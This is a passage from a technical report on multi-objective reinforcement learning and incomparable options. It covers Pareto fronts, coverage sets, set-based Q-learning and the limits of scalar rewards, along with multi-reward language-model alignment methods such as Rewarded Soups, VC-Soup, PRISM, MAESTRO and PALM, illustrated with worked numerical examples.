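There are infinitely many weight vectors, so trying a grid of them may miss some policies. Evenly spaced weights also don't produce evenly spread policies, as de Weck and Willcox warn in an MIT lecture on multi-objective optimisation. With two objectives, it is better to choose each weight using the earlier results. Suppose a weight of 1 on the first objective yields a policy with return (8, 3), and a weight of 0 yields one with return (3, 8). Both score 5.5 at a weight of 0.5, so the next run uses that weight. If it finds a policy with return (6, 6), this policy ties with one of the earlier policies at 0.4 and with the other at 0.6, so those weights are tried next. If no policy scores more than 6 at either weight, the search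 can stop, because the three policies include a best one for every weight. This works because the best achievable score, plotted against the weight, is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines. It is therefore convex and can't rise above a known line between two points where it touches that line.

Large problems require approximating the Pareto front. Ropke (2026) extends established methods to learning the front by decomposing the problem into single-objective ones. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) fine-tunes the policies next to large gaps in the front found so far. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) instead trains one policy that takes the weights on the objectives as an input, so that changing the weights changes the behaviour.

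### Carrying sets of value vectors

The other family of algorithms works with all the trade-offs at once. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that follows. A set-based method stores a set of vectors instead. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) = \Big\{\mathbf{R}(s,a) + \gamma \mathbf{v} \; : \; \mathbf{v} \in \mathrm{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)\Big\},$$

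where ND removes the dominated vectors from a set.

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and the actions in $s'$ lead to total rewards of (4, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 2). The second dominates the third, so the third is discarded. If the action in $s$ that leads to $s'$ earns (0, 1), that action's set is {(4, 1), (1, 4)}. If another action in $s$ ends the run with (2, 2), then $s$ has three undominated vectors, which were found without assigning weights to the objectives.

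*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which learns sets of non-dominated value vectors from experience. For each action, the algorithm stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors and adds the two when needed. It can therefore refine the reward estimate without matching old vectors to new ones. To follow a policy after training, it picks a vector in the starting state, subtracts the immediate reward, divides by $\gamma$, and looks for the result among the next state's vectors.

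The main drawback is the size of the sets. If an action can lead to any of three states, each with ten undominated vectors, there are 1,000 ways to choose one vector per state, each giving a different average. Roijers and colleagues report that White's original set-based method is feasible only for small problems. One remedy is an approximate front, which contains, for every possible policy, some policy at most $\epsilon$ worse on each objective. This can lose the distinctions that the small-improvement test relies on. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the approximate front may keep A = (8, 3) and drop the better A+ = (8.5, 3).

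Sets of vectors also change which policies are worth considering. White gave an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If a policy must always take the same action, none of the three possible policies dominates another. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the third action returns (10, 10). But alternating between the first two returns about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. A single-objective problem of this kind always has a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With several objectives, a policy may look undominated only because the designer ruled out policies that vary over time.

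### Policies that no weighted sum finds

Suppose three policies have the same returns as the earlier answers: A = (8, 3), B = (3, 8) and M = (5.4, 5.4). All three are on the Pareto front, but M is never best under a weighted sum because it lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to B. Maximizing a weighted sum selects the point furthest out in the direction set by the weights, and a point in a dent is never the furthest out. De Weck and Willcox note that trying more finely spaced weights doesn't solve this problem.

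In this field, the *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best under at least one weight vector. A *convex coverage set* is a subset of the convex hull that still contains a best policy for every weight vector. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the general definition, which allows any family of utility functions in place of the weights.

These sets match the choice rules in the previous section. The Pareto front contains the maximal policies under Pareto dominance, and the convex hull contains the E-admissible ones. A coverage set can be smaller than either, since it needs only one of several tied policies. It is enough for someone who will eventually settle on a weight, but it doesn't faithfully represent an incomplete ranking, because it omits M even though no available policy is better than M.

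A nonlinear function can select M. The Chebyshev function, for instance, ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, with the smallest ranked best. If the ideal point is (8, 8) and the weights are equal, A and B each have a weighted shortfall of 2.5 and M has one of 1.3. According to Roijers and colleagues, Perny and Weng showed that a version of this function can make any policy on the Pareto front the best one, given suitable weights.

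M is dominated if the system may mix policies, because flipping a coin before each run to choose between A and B gives an average return of (5.5, 5.5). More generally, *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that the Pareto front and the convex hull coincide once random policies are allowed. Roijers and colleagues conclude that computing the full Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the user's utility may be nonlinear. Otherwise, a convex coverage set is enough, with mixtures of its members if necessary.

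I don't think this is a good enough reason to discard M. Roijers and colleagues themselves give the example of a system that recommends drug treatments. It might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with few side effects. The averages look excellent, but neither patient gets them. Lederman's Negative Dominance puzzle arises here too, since the coin flip beats M although neither A nor B does. Anyone who finds Negative Dominance convincing should also be wary of using mixtures to remove policies from the front.

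### Applying the utility before or after averaging

The treatment example shows why the order of two calculations matters. Given a utility function $u$, a designer can average the vectors and then apply $u$, or apply $u$ to each run and then average:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the utility $u$ of the expected return vector *scalarised expected returns*, and the expected utility of the return vector *expected scalarised returns*. Work in this field usually uses the first. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum.

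Now let $u$ be the product of the two scores, so that it favors balance. Assume that every run of A, B or M earns exactly its listed scores.

| Policy | Average first, then multiply | Multiply first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 | (24 + 24) / 2 = 24 |
| M | 5.4 × 5.4 = 29.16 | 5.4 × 5.4 = 29.16 |

The coin flip is better under the first calculation, and M is better under the second. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example. They recommend averaging first when the same person uses a policy many times and the rewards accumulate, and applying the utility first when each run affects a different person, as in treating patients.

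Averaging before applying the utility also violates the independence axiom, under which a coin flip between two equally good options is as good as either. A and B each score 24, but a coin flip between them scores 30.25. A set of nonlinear utilities applied after averaging therefore falls outside the multi-utility theorem for lotteries, whereas applying the utilities before averaging is ordinary expected utility.

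Applying a nonlinear utility first makes learning harder. Standard algorithms add the reward already earned to the reward still to come, but a nonlinear utility of a sum isn't the sum of the utilities. The best action can then depend on the rewards already earned. Suppose that utility is the lower of two reward totals, and that the system must choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings the lower total to 7 rather than 3. If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings the lower total to 5 rather than 4.

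*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) defines a form of dominance for designers who don't know the utility function but want to apply it before averaging. It extends first-order stochastic dominance to several objectives. One policy dominates another if its chance of scoring at or below a given level on every objective is never higher than the other's, and is lower for some choice of levels. The coin flip has a 50% chance of scoring at or below (8, 3), while M has no chance. But M is certain to score at or below (5.4, 5.4), and the coin flip never does. Neither dominates the other, so M is kept even when mixing is allowed. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated their learning algorithm only on bandit problems, which are repeated one-step choices.

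### What a scalar Markov reward can express

A designer might hope to avoid vectors by finding one clever reward that produces the desired trade-off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the options are very limited. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The task comes with a rule that turns the returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ into a complete ranking of all policies.
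- The scalar reward is Markov, and everything else stays the same, including the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor.
- The scalar reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies, rather than only the best policy.

If any scalar reward meets these conditions, then so does some weighted sum $w_1R_1 + \dots + w_kR_k$ with real weights.

The proof describes each policy by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Every return is a linear function of these frequencies. Since the rule depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, two policies that agree on all of them must also have the same scalar return. Skalse and Abate extend this from the frequencies that policies can produce to the whole flat space containing them. A linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ other linear functions do must be a combination of those functions,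 and the coefficients of that combination are the weights.

For a task that no scalar reward can express, take a single state with two actions that earn (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rank policies by their lower return. If a policy takes the first action with probability $p$, its vector return is

$$\mathbf{J} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,(p,\; 1-p).$$

The best policy has $p = 1/2$, while $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ are equally bad. If a scalar reward gives the two actions $r_1$ and $r_2$, the return is $(p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2)/(1-\gamma)$, which is linear in $p$. The return at $p = 1/2$ is therefore the average of the returns at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. It can't be higher than both, so no choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives the required ranking.

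The third condition is essential. Skalse and Abate show that some scalar reward can make any given policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They require the reward to match the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

The theorem covers only complete rankings, so it doesn't apply to Pareto dominance. The simpler argument from the start of the report does, because a scalar return ranks every pair of policies and Pareto dominance leaves some pairs unranked. The theorem shows that scalar rewards are restrictive even for a designer who is willing to rank everything. For example, ranking policies by caution and using usefulness only to break ties gives a complete ranking, but no scalar Markov reward expresses it except in degenerate cases.

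### Planning from partially ordered goals

In all these methods the designer starts with numerical objectives. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, start from an incomplete ranking and derive the objectives from it. In their example, Bob has a robot bee that pollinates his garden, and he distinguishes four outcomes:

- $p_1$: it pollinates the tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower
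- $p_2$: it pollinates two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids
- $p_3$: it pollinates only tulips
- $p_4$: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing

Bob ranks $p_1$ highest and $p_4$ lowest, and finds $p_2$ and $p_3$ incomparable. The method has four steps:

1. Write each goal as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.
2. Turn the formulas into an automaton, a simple machine whose state tracks which goals the robot has met so far. Group all of its states by the best goals met, and order the groups by Bob's ranking.
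3. Combine the automaton with a model of the garden, and create several objectives, each of which is the probability of ending in a particular group of outcomes.
4. Find Pareto-optimal policies for these objectives with any standard solver.

A multi-utility representation guarantees that suitable objectives exist. In the simplest version, each outcome has one objective, the probability of ending with something at least as good. For Bob, these are the probabilities of $p_1$, of $p_1$ or $p_2$, and of $p_1$ or $p_3$, plus a fourth that is always 1. Each probability is the average of one of the zero-or-one step functions from the previous section. Comparing these probabilities can show that one policy offers better chances than another, but they don't measure how good a lottery is.

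Rahmani and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated in the corresponding ranking of policies. There are three such rankings, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Their *weak* order uses the objectives just described. The *weak\** order uses the probabilities of avoiding everything at or below a given outcome. The *strong* order uses every group of outcomes that includes everything better than its members, which makes it ordinary stochastic dominance. Two policies, adapted from an abstract example of theirs, show the difference:

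| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies have a 0.5 chance of $p_1$ or $p_2$ and a 0.3 chance of $p_1$ or $p_3$. The weak order also counts the chance of $p_1$, so it ranks Y higher. The weak\* order counts the chance of avoiding $p_4$, so it ranks X higher. The strong order counts both and leaves the policies unranked. All three sets of objectives represent Bob's ranking of the four outcomes perfectly, but the weak and weak\* orders rank the two policies in opposite ways. Rahmani and colleagues describe the strong order as conservative, but leaving the policies unranked seems right here, because nothing Bob has said settles whether a chance of the best outcome is worth a greater risk of the worst.

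In their simulation, the robot has enough battery for 12 steps and must cope with rain and a roaming bird. For each order, they drew 1,000 random weight vectors and computed the best policy for each one. As the theorem predicts, none of the policies dominated another. Under the weak order, one weight vector gave a policy that achieved $p_2$ with probability 0.806 and $p_3$ with probability 0.119, while another gave a policy with probabilities 0.011 and 0.741, respectively. The set of policies therefore preserves the incomparability of $p_2$ and $p_3$, but each policy in it comes from a complete ranking.

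Equal weights are not neutral either. When the robot always moved as intended, equal weights under the weak order produced $p_3$ about 70% of the time and $p_2$ about 5%. When its moves succeeded only 70% of the time, they produced $p_3$ 12% of the time and $p_2$ 82%. Bob's preferences were the same in both cases, and the change came entirely from what was easier to achieve.

### Whether the front identifies incomparability

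Pareto optimisation is useful for ruling out bad options, as in a simulation study of liver allocation that compared hundreds of policies and left the final choice to policymakers. But Wang argues that it can't identify hard choices, because neither the front nor any later step of the optimisation separates incomparable options from the two other kinds of pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

In the first, one option is clearly better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates if enjoying cake is one of the objectives, but nobody finds the choice hard. A less extreme case is D = (8, 1) and E = (7.9, 9). E is slightly less useful than D but much more cautious. Pareto dominance leaves them unranked because D scores higher if the weight on usefulness is above about 0.988.

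A narrower set of weights deals with this well. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, E wins by 8.56 to 3.8 at one end and by 8.34 to 5.2 at the other. In general, when one option gains on one score and loses on the other, this range leaves the pair unranked only if the gain is between two-thirds and one and a half times the loss, and E's gain is 80 times its loss. However, if the range is too wide, some easy choices will still look hard, and if it is too narrow, some hard choices will look easy. The right range can't be worked out from the front, so it has to come from people's judgements.

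Indifference is harder to represent, because the Pareto order can treat two options as incomparable when a person ranks them as equal. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a basket of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither basket dominates, so the Pareto order treats them as incomparable. The pair also appears to pass the small-improvement test, because adding an apple to the first basket still leaves the two unranked. But the shopper would now prefer the first basket. The test reveals incomparability only when it uses the person's own judgements.

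Drago and colleagues separate the two relations within a vector model, but they allow indifference between options only when the options score equally on every objective. This doesn't cover Wang's shopper, who is indifferent between baskets with different contents.

With two objectives, narrowing the range of weights doesn't help either. The shopper's baskets tie only when apples have a weight of 0.6, so if the range includes any other weight, at least one utility function scores one basket higher than the other. Using only the weight 0.6 would represent the shopper's indifference correctly, but it would also rank every other pair, so no two baskets could be incomparable.

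With three or more objectives, a set of weight vectors can represent both ties and incomparability. Suppose a traveller compares holidays by money saved on flights, money saved on hotels, and the beauty of the architecture. A euro saved is worth the same either way, but there is no exact exchange rate between money and beauty. The designer can give both kinds of savings the same weight and let that weight vary relative to the weight on beauty. Two equally beautiful holidays with the same total cost will then tie under every weight vector in the set, while a cheaper holiday and a more beautiful one may remain incomparable. A set of nonlinear utilities can do the same with only two objectives, if every utility gives equal values to options that the person finds equally good. Wang's claim that the concept of optimality conflicts with incomparability is therefore too strong for sets of utilities,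 and Wang's own proposal uses several reward models with different weights. But the designer has to know which trade-offs are exact and which are open, and a Pareto front doesn't contain that information.

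## Language models trained on several reward dimensions

Developers who want a language model to be both helpful and harmless often train a separate reward model for each quality. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), for example, scores answers with two small reward models fitted to the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Each answer then has a vector reward, so the Pareto fronts of the previous section apply here too. There are far too many possible texts to store a set of value vectors for each, so most methods use weighted sums and differ mainly in who chooses the weights and when.

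### Fixing the weights before training

In the simplest method, the developer chooses weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that sum to 1 and trains the model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x, y)\Big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the solution for a single reward, and it carries over to a weighted sum:

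$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x, y) / \lambda\big).$$

The trained model still gives varied answers, but their probabilities don't distinguish a plain improvement from a conflict between values that leaves options incomparable. Suppose that A = (8, 3), B = (3, 8) and A+ = (8.5, 3) were equally likely before training, with equal weights and $\lambda = 1$. A+ scores 5.75 and the other two score 5.5, so A+ becomes $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28, times as likely as either one, even though it improves on A but is worse than B on the second dimension.

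Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, keep the fixed weights but change how the objectives combine in each update. Training estimates an *advantage* for every objective, which is how much better than expected a given choice of word turned out to be. In a weighted sum, a gain in helpfulness can cancel an equal loss in harmlessness, so the model learns nothing from that choice. Tan and colleagues argue that training can get stuck at poor compromises this way, when a temporary loss on one objective would have led to a better policy. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, replaces the weighted sum of advantages $A_k$ with

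$$\tilde{A} = \sum_k w_k m_k A_k, \qquad m_k = \begin{cases} 2\sigma(-S_{-k}/\tau) & \text{if } A_k < 0 \text{ and } S_{-k} \ge 0, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_{-k}$ combines the advantages of all objectives other than $k$. With two objectives, it is the other objective's advantage. A loss on objective $k$ counts less when the others gain more, and a low temperature $\tau$ makes this effect sharper.

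Suppose a word choice has an advantage of +2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, with equal weights. The weighted sum is 0.5. With $\tau = 1$, the method counts only 24% of the loss, so the total rises to 0.88. The best temperature in Tan and colleagues' tests was 0.05, which makes the loss almost disappear. At that temperature, if the advantages are +1 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, the method gives +0.5 even though the weighted sum is −0.5, because $m_k$ depends on how much the other objectives gain and not on how much objective $k$ loses.

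The method only partly departs from weighted sums. Tan and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how training converges, that the leniency fades as the available gains run out, so the developer's weights still determine where training is heading.

They trained Llama 3.1 models on HH-RLHF and the safety dataset BeaverTails. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally on HH-RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 7.49 across the two, as scored by another language model. The best competing multi-objective method, which looks for updates that improve every objective at once, scored 7.03. A model trained on just one of the two rewards scored 7.13, higher than any of the competing multi-objective methods.

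### Merging separately trained models

Changing fixed weights means training again. Rewarded Soups, introduced by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues in 2023, avoids this by training one copy of the model per objective and averaging the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2.$$

The user can choose the reward weights after training, and changing them only requires averaging the models' parameters again. But Lee and colleagues point out that training does not optimise the merged model for the chosen weights. The method relies on averaged parameters producing a good compromise in behaviour.

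Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, blame poor merges on comparisons where the values disagree about which response is better, and remove many of these before training:

1. For each pair, they calculate how much higher the preferred response scores on each of the $n$ values, after putting the scores on a common scale. This gives a gap vector $\mathbf{g}$.
2. They measure consistency as $\sum_i g_i / (\sqrt{n}\,\|\mathbf{g}\|)$, which is 1 when every value favours the preferred response equally and 0 when gains and losses cancel.
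3. They discard pairs below a threshold and train one model per value with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.
4. They merge these models using many different weights and keep the merged models that no other dominates.

In the medical example, the filter removes exactly the difficult comparisons. If the two scores already share a scale, the consistency is 0.71 for preferring A+ to A, 0.05 for preferring A+ to B and 0 for preferring A to B. A threshold of 0.7, which Xu and colleagues use in one experiment, keeps only the first comparison. With two values, a threshold of $\cos 45°$ (about 0.707) keeps a pair only if the preferred response is at least as good on both. The remaining data then follow Pareto dominance and do not rank A against B.

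The trained models still rank A and B, however, because DPO fits an implicit scalar reward. This reward gives every response a number based on how much more likely training has made it. If the training data don't compare A and B, their order depends on how the model generalises from other data.

Xu and colleagues tested each step with LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF. The scores come from reward models, and higher is better.

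| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness, filtered pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness, filtered pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the filtered models (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement and also reduces the difference in helpfulness between the two specialised models from 3.99 to 0.85. Xu and colleagues likewise find that stricter filtering moves the front outwards but shortens it, so users get better compromises but fewer distinct ones to choose from.

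With honesty added as a third value, VC-Soup averaged 2.39 across the three scores, compared with 0.19 for ordinary merging and 1.42 for DPO on a weighted sum of the three training losses. Weighted-sum DPO scored higher than VC-Soup on harmlessness, at 0.46 compared with 0.11.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine predictions instead of parameters. Their system, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce failures of any kind. All of them share one network, with a different learned prefix for each policy. To choose each word, PRISM adds the positive policies' scores for the possible next words, using weights $\alpha_k$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the negative policy's scores. The underlying objective is

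$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\,\psi(\mathbf{R})\Big] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

where $\mu$ is a reference policy, $\eta$ controls how far training may move from it, and $\psi$ is large whenever any one reward is low.

The extra term can favour balanced answers like M = (5.4, 5.4), which no weighted sum selects. If $\psi$ is 10 minus the lower score, both $\alpha$ values are 0.75 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, then M scores 5.8, A+ scores about 5.1, and A and B score 4.75. This partly addresses the objection that enough helpfulness can make up for a serious safety failure. But the combined score still ranks M above A+, although neither dominates the other.

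Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that combine the rewards first, using science questions and rewards for correctness and following a required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PRISM's combined score on two datasets was 62.7, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it led by only 0.6 points. The DeepSeek model's gain came mostly from formatting. On GPQA, the harder dataset, it followed the format 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%. Correctness and formatting don't inherently conflict, so these results provide little evidence about hard trade-offs.

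### One model that takes the weights as input

A user can also state the weights in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' system, MAESTRO, puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each question. During training, the system draws a weight vector, writes it into the prompt and rewards the response using the same weights.

The model needs practice with the right weights. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly near-equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but failed for humour and helpfulness, where drawing more extreme weights worked better. They therefore adjust the distribution during training:

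$$\max_\theta \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathbf{w}))\big].$$

The Dirichlet distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})$, generates weight vectors $\mathbf{w}$, and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ determines whether they cluster in the middle or near the extremes. $\mathbf{J}$ is the model's average reward vector when the prompt states $\mathbf{w}$. Each round first shifts the distribution towards weights where the model scores poorly, then trains the model on weights drawn from it.

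Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and a set of Reddit posts for summarisation. The table gives their results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area, measured from a fixed low point, of the score combinations that at least one of the trained policies matches or beats. A larger value means a better Pareto front.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
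|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups (merges models trained on mixed rewards) | at least 18.8 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context (states target reward levels in the prompt) | 20.1 | 6.60 |
| Panacea (builds the weights into the network's layers) | 20.4 | 7.72 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 |

Training a separate model for each of 11 weightings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded the resulting Pareto front. Changing the weights also changed the answers. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model answered a question about which animals one can hunt for fun by listing some. With equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

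The same weights can mean different things in different systems. In MAESTRO they are exchange rates between rewards. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also use them as targets. For a weight vector $\mathbf{p}$, their objective is

$$c_1\, \mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{J} - c_2 \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}], \mathbf{p}) - \phi\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights, $\phi$ is the difference allowed without penalty, and the training procedure adjusts $c_1$ and $c_2$. A user who enters 0.8 and 0.2 is therefore also asking for average rewards close to 0.8 and 0.2. In a small fishing and wood-gathering task, He and colleagues found that policies trained on weighted sums tended to pursue mainly one of the two goals, while their method kept the rewards roughly in the requested proportions.

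### What the user's weight decides

Merging, PRISM and weight-conditioned models let the developer finish training without settling the trade-off. But a user who supplies a weight gets a complete ranking. With a weight of 0.45 on usefulness, the order from best to worst is B, A+, M, A, and with 0.55 it is A+, A, M, B. The vector reward has moved the decision from the developer to the user, who may have no better reason than the developer to choose 0.45 over 0.55.

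MAESTRO's prompt also doesn't let a user specify that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. The user could enter 0.4, then 0.6, and compare the results. An ideal system would return B the first time and A+ the second, which would show that the choice depends on a weight the user can't justify. This check is easy with one conditioned model, but the user has to know to run it and has to treat the two answers as a disagreement rather than as two attempts at the same task.

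### The case for deciding late

Even if any choice of weights produces a complete ranking, it can help to delay that choice until the user's weights are known. Gans proves this by comparing a model trained on one fixed weighting with a system that keeps the original model's full range of responses and selects among them using those weights.

Suppose half of the users put a weight of 0.6 on usefulness and the other half put 0.4. A model trained at 0.6 with a very small $\lambda$ almost always gives A+. A+ scores 6.3 for the first group and 5.2 for the second, an average of 5.75. The late-choosing system gives the second group B instead, which scores 6.0 and raises the average to 6.15.

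The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible responses, and the original model can produce all of them.
- Each user's objective is a weighted sum, and the system learns the weights before it selects a response.
- Some users' weights differ from the training weights in a way that changes which response is best, and each of the two weightings has a single best response.
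- $\lambda$ is small enough for the trained model to concentrate on the response that is best under the training weights.
- The late-choosing system scores every response accurately and finds the best one.

The proof uses the exponential formula given earlier. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the odds of any response other than the one favoured in training fall towards zero, so users with different needs almost never get the response they favour. Late selection is at least as good for every weight, so the conclusion holds however one adds up users' scores.

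The search assumption is hard to meet. If the original model writes the best response once in 10,000 attempts, a system that generates 16 drafts has about a 0.16% chance of including it. Gans accepts that fixing the reward weights during training can be better when generating many drafts is too slow or expensive. When everyone shares a stable objective and the reward measures it accurately, training towards that objective does at least as well as using the original model without selection. Weight-conditioned models, which the theorem doesn't cover, are a compromise. Much of the search happens during training, but the user can still choose the weights.

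Incomparability undermines a different assumption, that the system eventually learns the right weights. A user who finds A+ and B incomparable may never have a more exact weight to report. If so, a developer whose model always gives A+ hasn't given this user anything worse than B. The gain in Gans's theorem comes from people whose definite rankings differ. For incomparable options, the argument for waiting has to be that the user should choose rather than the developer.

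### Portfolios without weights

A provider could also offer a few finished policies and let users choose by looking at their answers. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, study how to select such a portfolio. They call a set of policies $P$ an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate portfolio if, for every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, some policy $\pi$ in $P$ satisfies

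$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}} - \delta,$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the weighted reward minus any penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the best achievable value. Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weights and trains a new policy only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. It then removes policies that the others make unnecessary.

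PALM's portfolio provably has at most $d\,(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha})^{d-1}$ policies for $d$ rewards, where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ mean stricter tolerances. This bound grows quickly with the number of rewards, but the largest portfolios in the four main experiments had only three to six policies. In one experiment with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weight vectors, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. Its portfolios generally had smaller worst-case shortfalls than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

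A portfolio built from evenly spaced weights can also include policies that give nearly the same answers. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a policy at one extreme. PALM instead selected weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, which gave an answer unlike those at either extreme.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a portfolio could serve as a menu of presets for users who can't specify weights. This comes closer to preserving incomparability. If the available answers are A and B, an exact portfolio contains both. When A+ becomes available, it replaces A, and B stays. The small-improvement test requires this pattern, which no single weight produces.

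However, the menu doesn't exactly match the set of incomparable options. Like a convex coverage set, it leaves out M. An exact portfolio also includes D = (8, 1) alongside E = (7.9, 9), although E is clearly better. Allowing a 2% shortfall is enough to drop D, but a 6% shortfall would also let the portfolio keep A instead of A+, losing a clear improvement. Covering only the admissible weights would remove D without letting A replace A+.

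The incomparability also disappears once the user picks a policy. PALM trains or configures each policy for one weight vector, so a user who picks a preset because of its answer to a medical question gets the same weights for every later question. To preserve the incomparability, the provider would have to show answers from several policies each time. That would take more computing and more of the user's attention, and Gans's analysis suggests that some people would ignore the extra information if using it took too much effort.

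## Learning vector rewards from judges who may answer "incomparable"

Most of the designs so far take the separate scores as given. To learn from people which pairs are incomparable, a developer needs data that distinguish incomparability from a tie, a guess or a disagreement between judges. The usual data don't make this distinction, because judges have to choose one of two options.

### What forced choices leave out

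Suppose a developer asks judges to compare A = (8, 3) with B = (3, 8), and the judges split evenly. The table lists five explanations for the split and, for each, how often the first-named option would win if the developer also asked about A+ = (8.5, 3).

| The judges | A over B | A+ over B | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| find A and B equally good, and judge carefully | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| find A and B equally good, and judge noisily | 50% | 56% | 56% |
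| find B incomparable with A and A+, and pick at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| don't know whether B is better, and guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| form two equal camps, one for usefulness and one for caution | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The noisy judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with equal weights. No number of comparisons between A and B can separate any of these explanations. Adding A+ separates indifference from the rest, which is the small-improvement test applied to choices, but incomparability, ignorance and disagreement still produce the same numbers. Asking each judge the same question several times would reveal the two camps, since their members repeat their answers. More information about the options should help the judges who were guessing.

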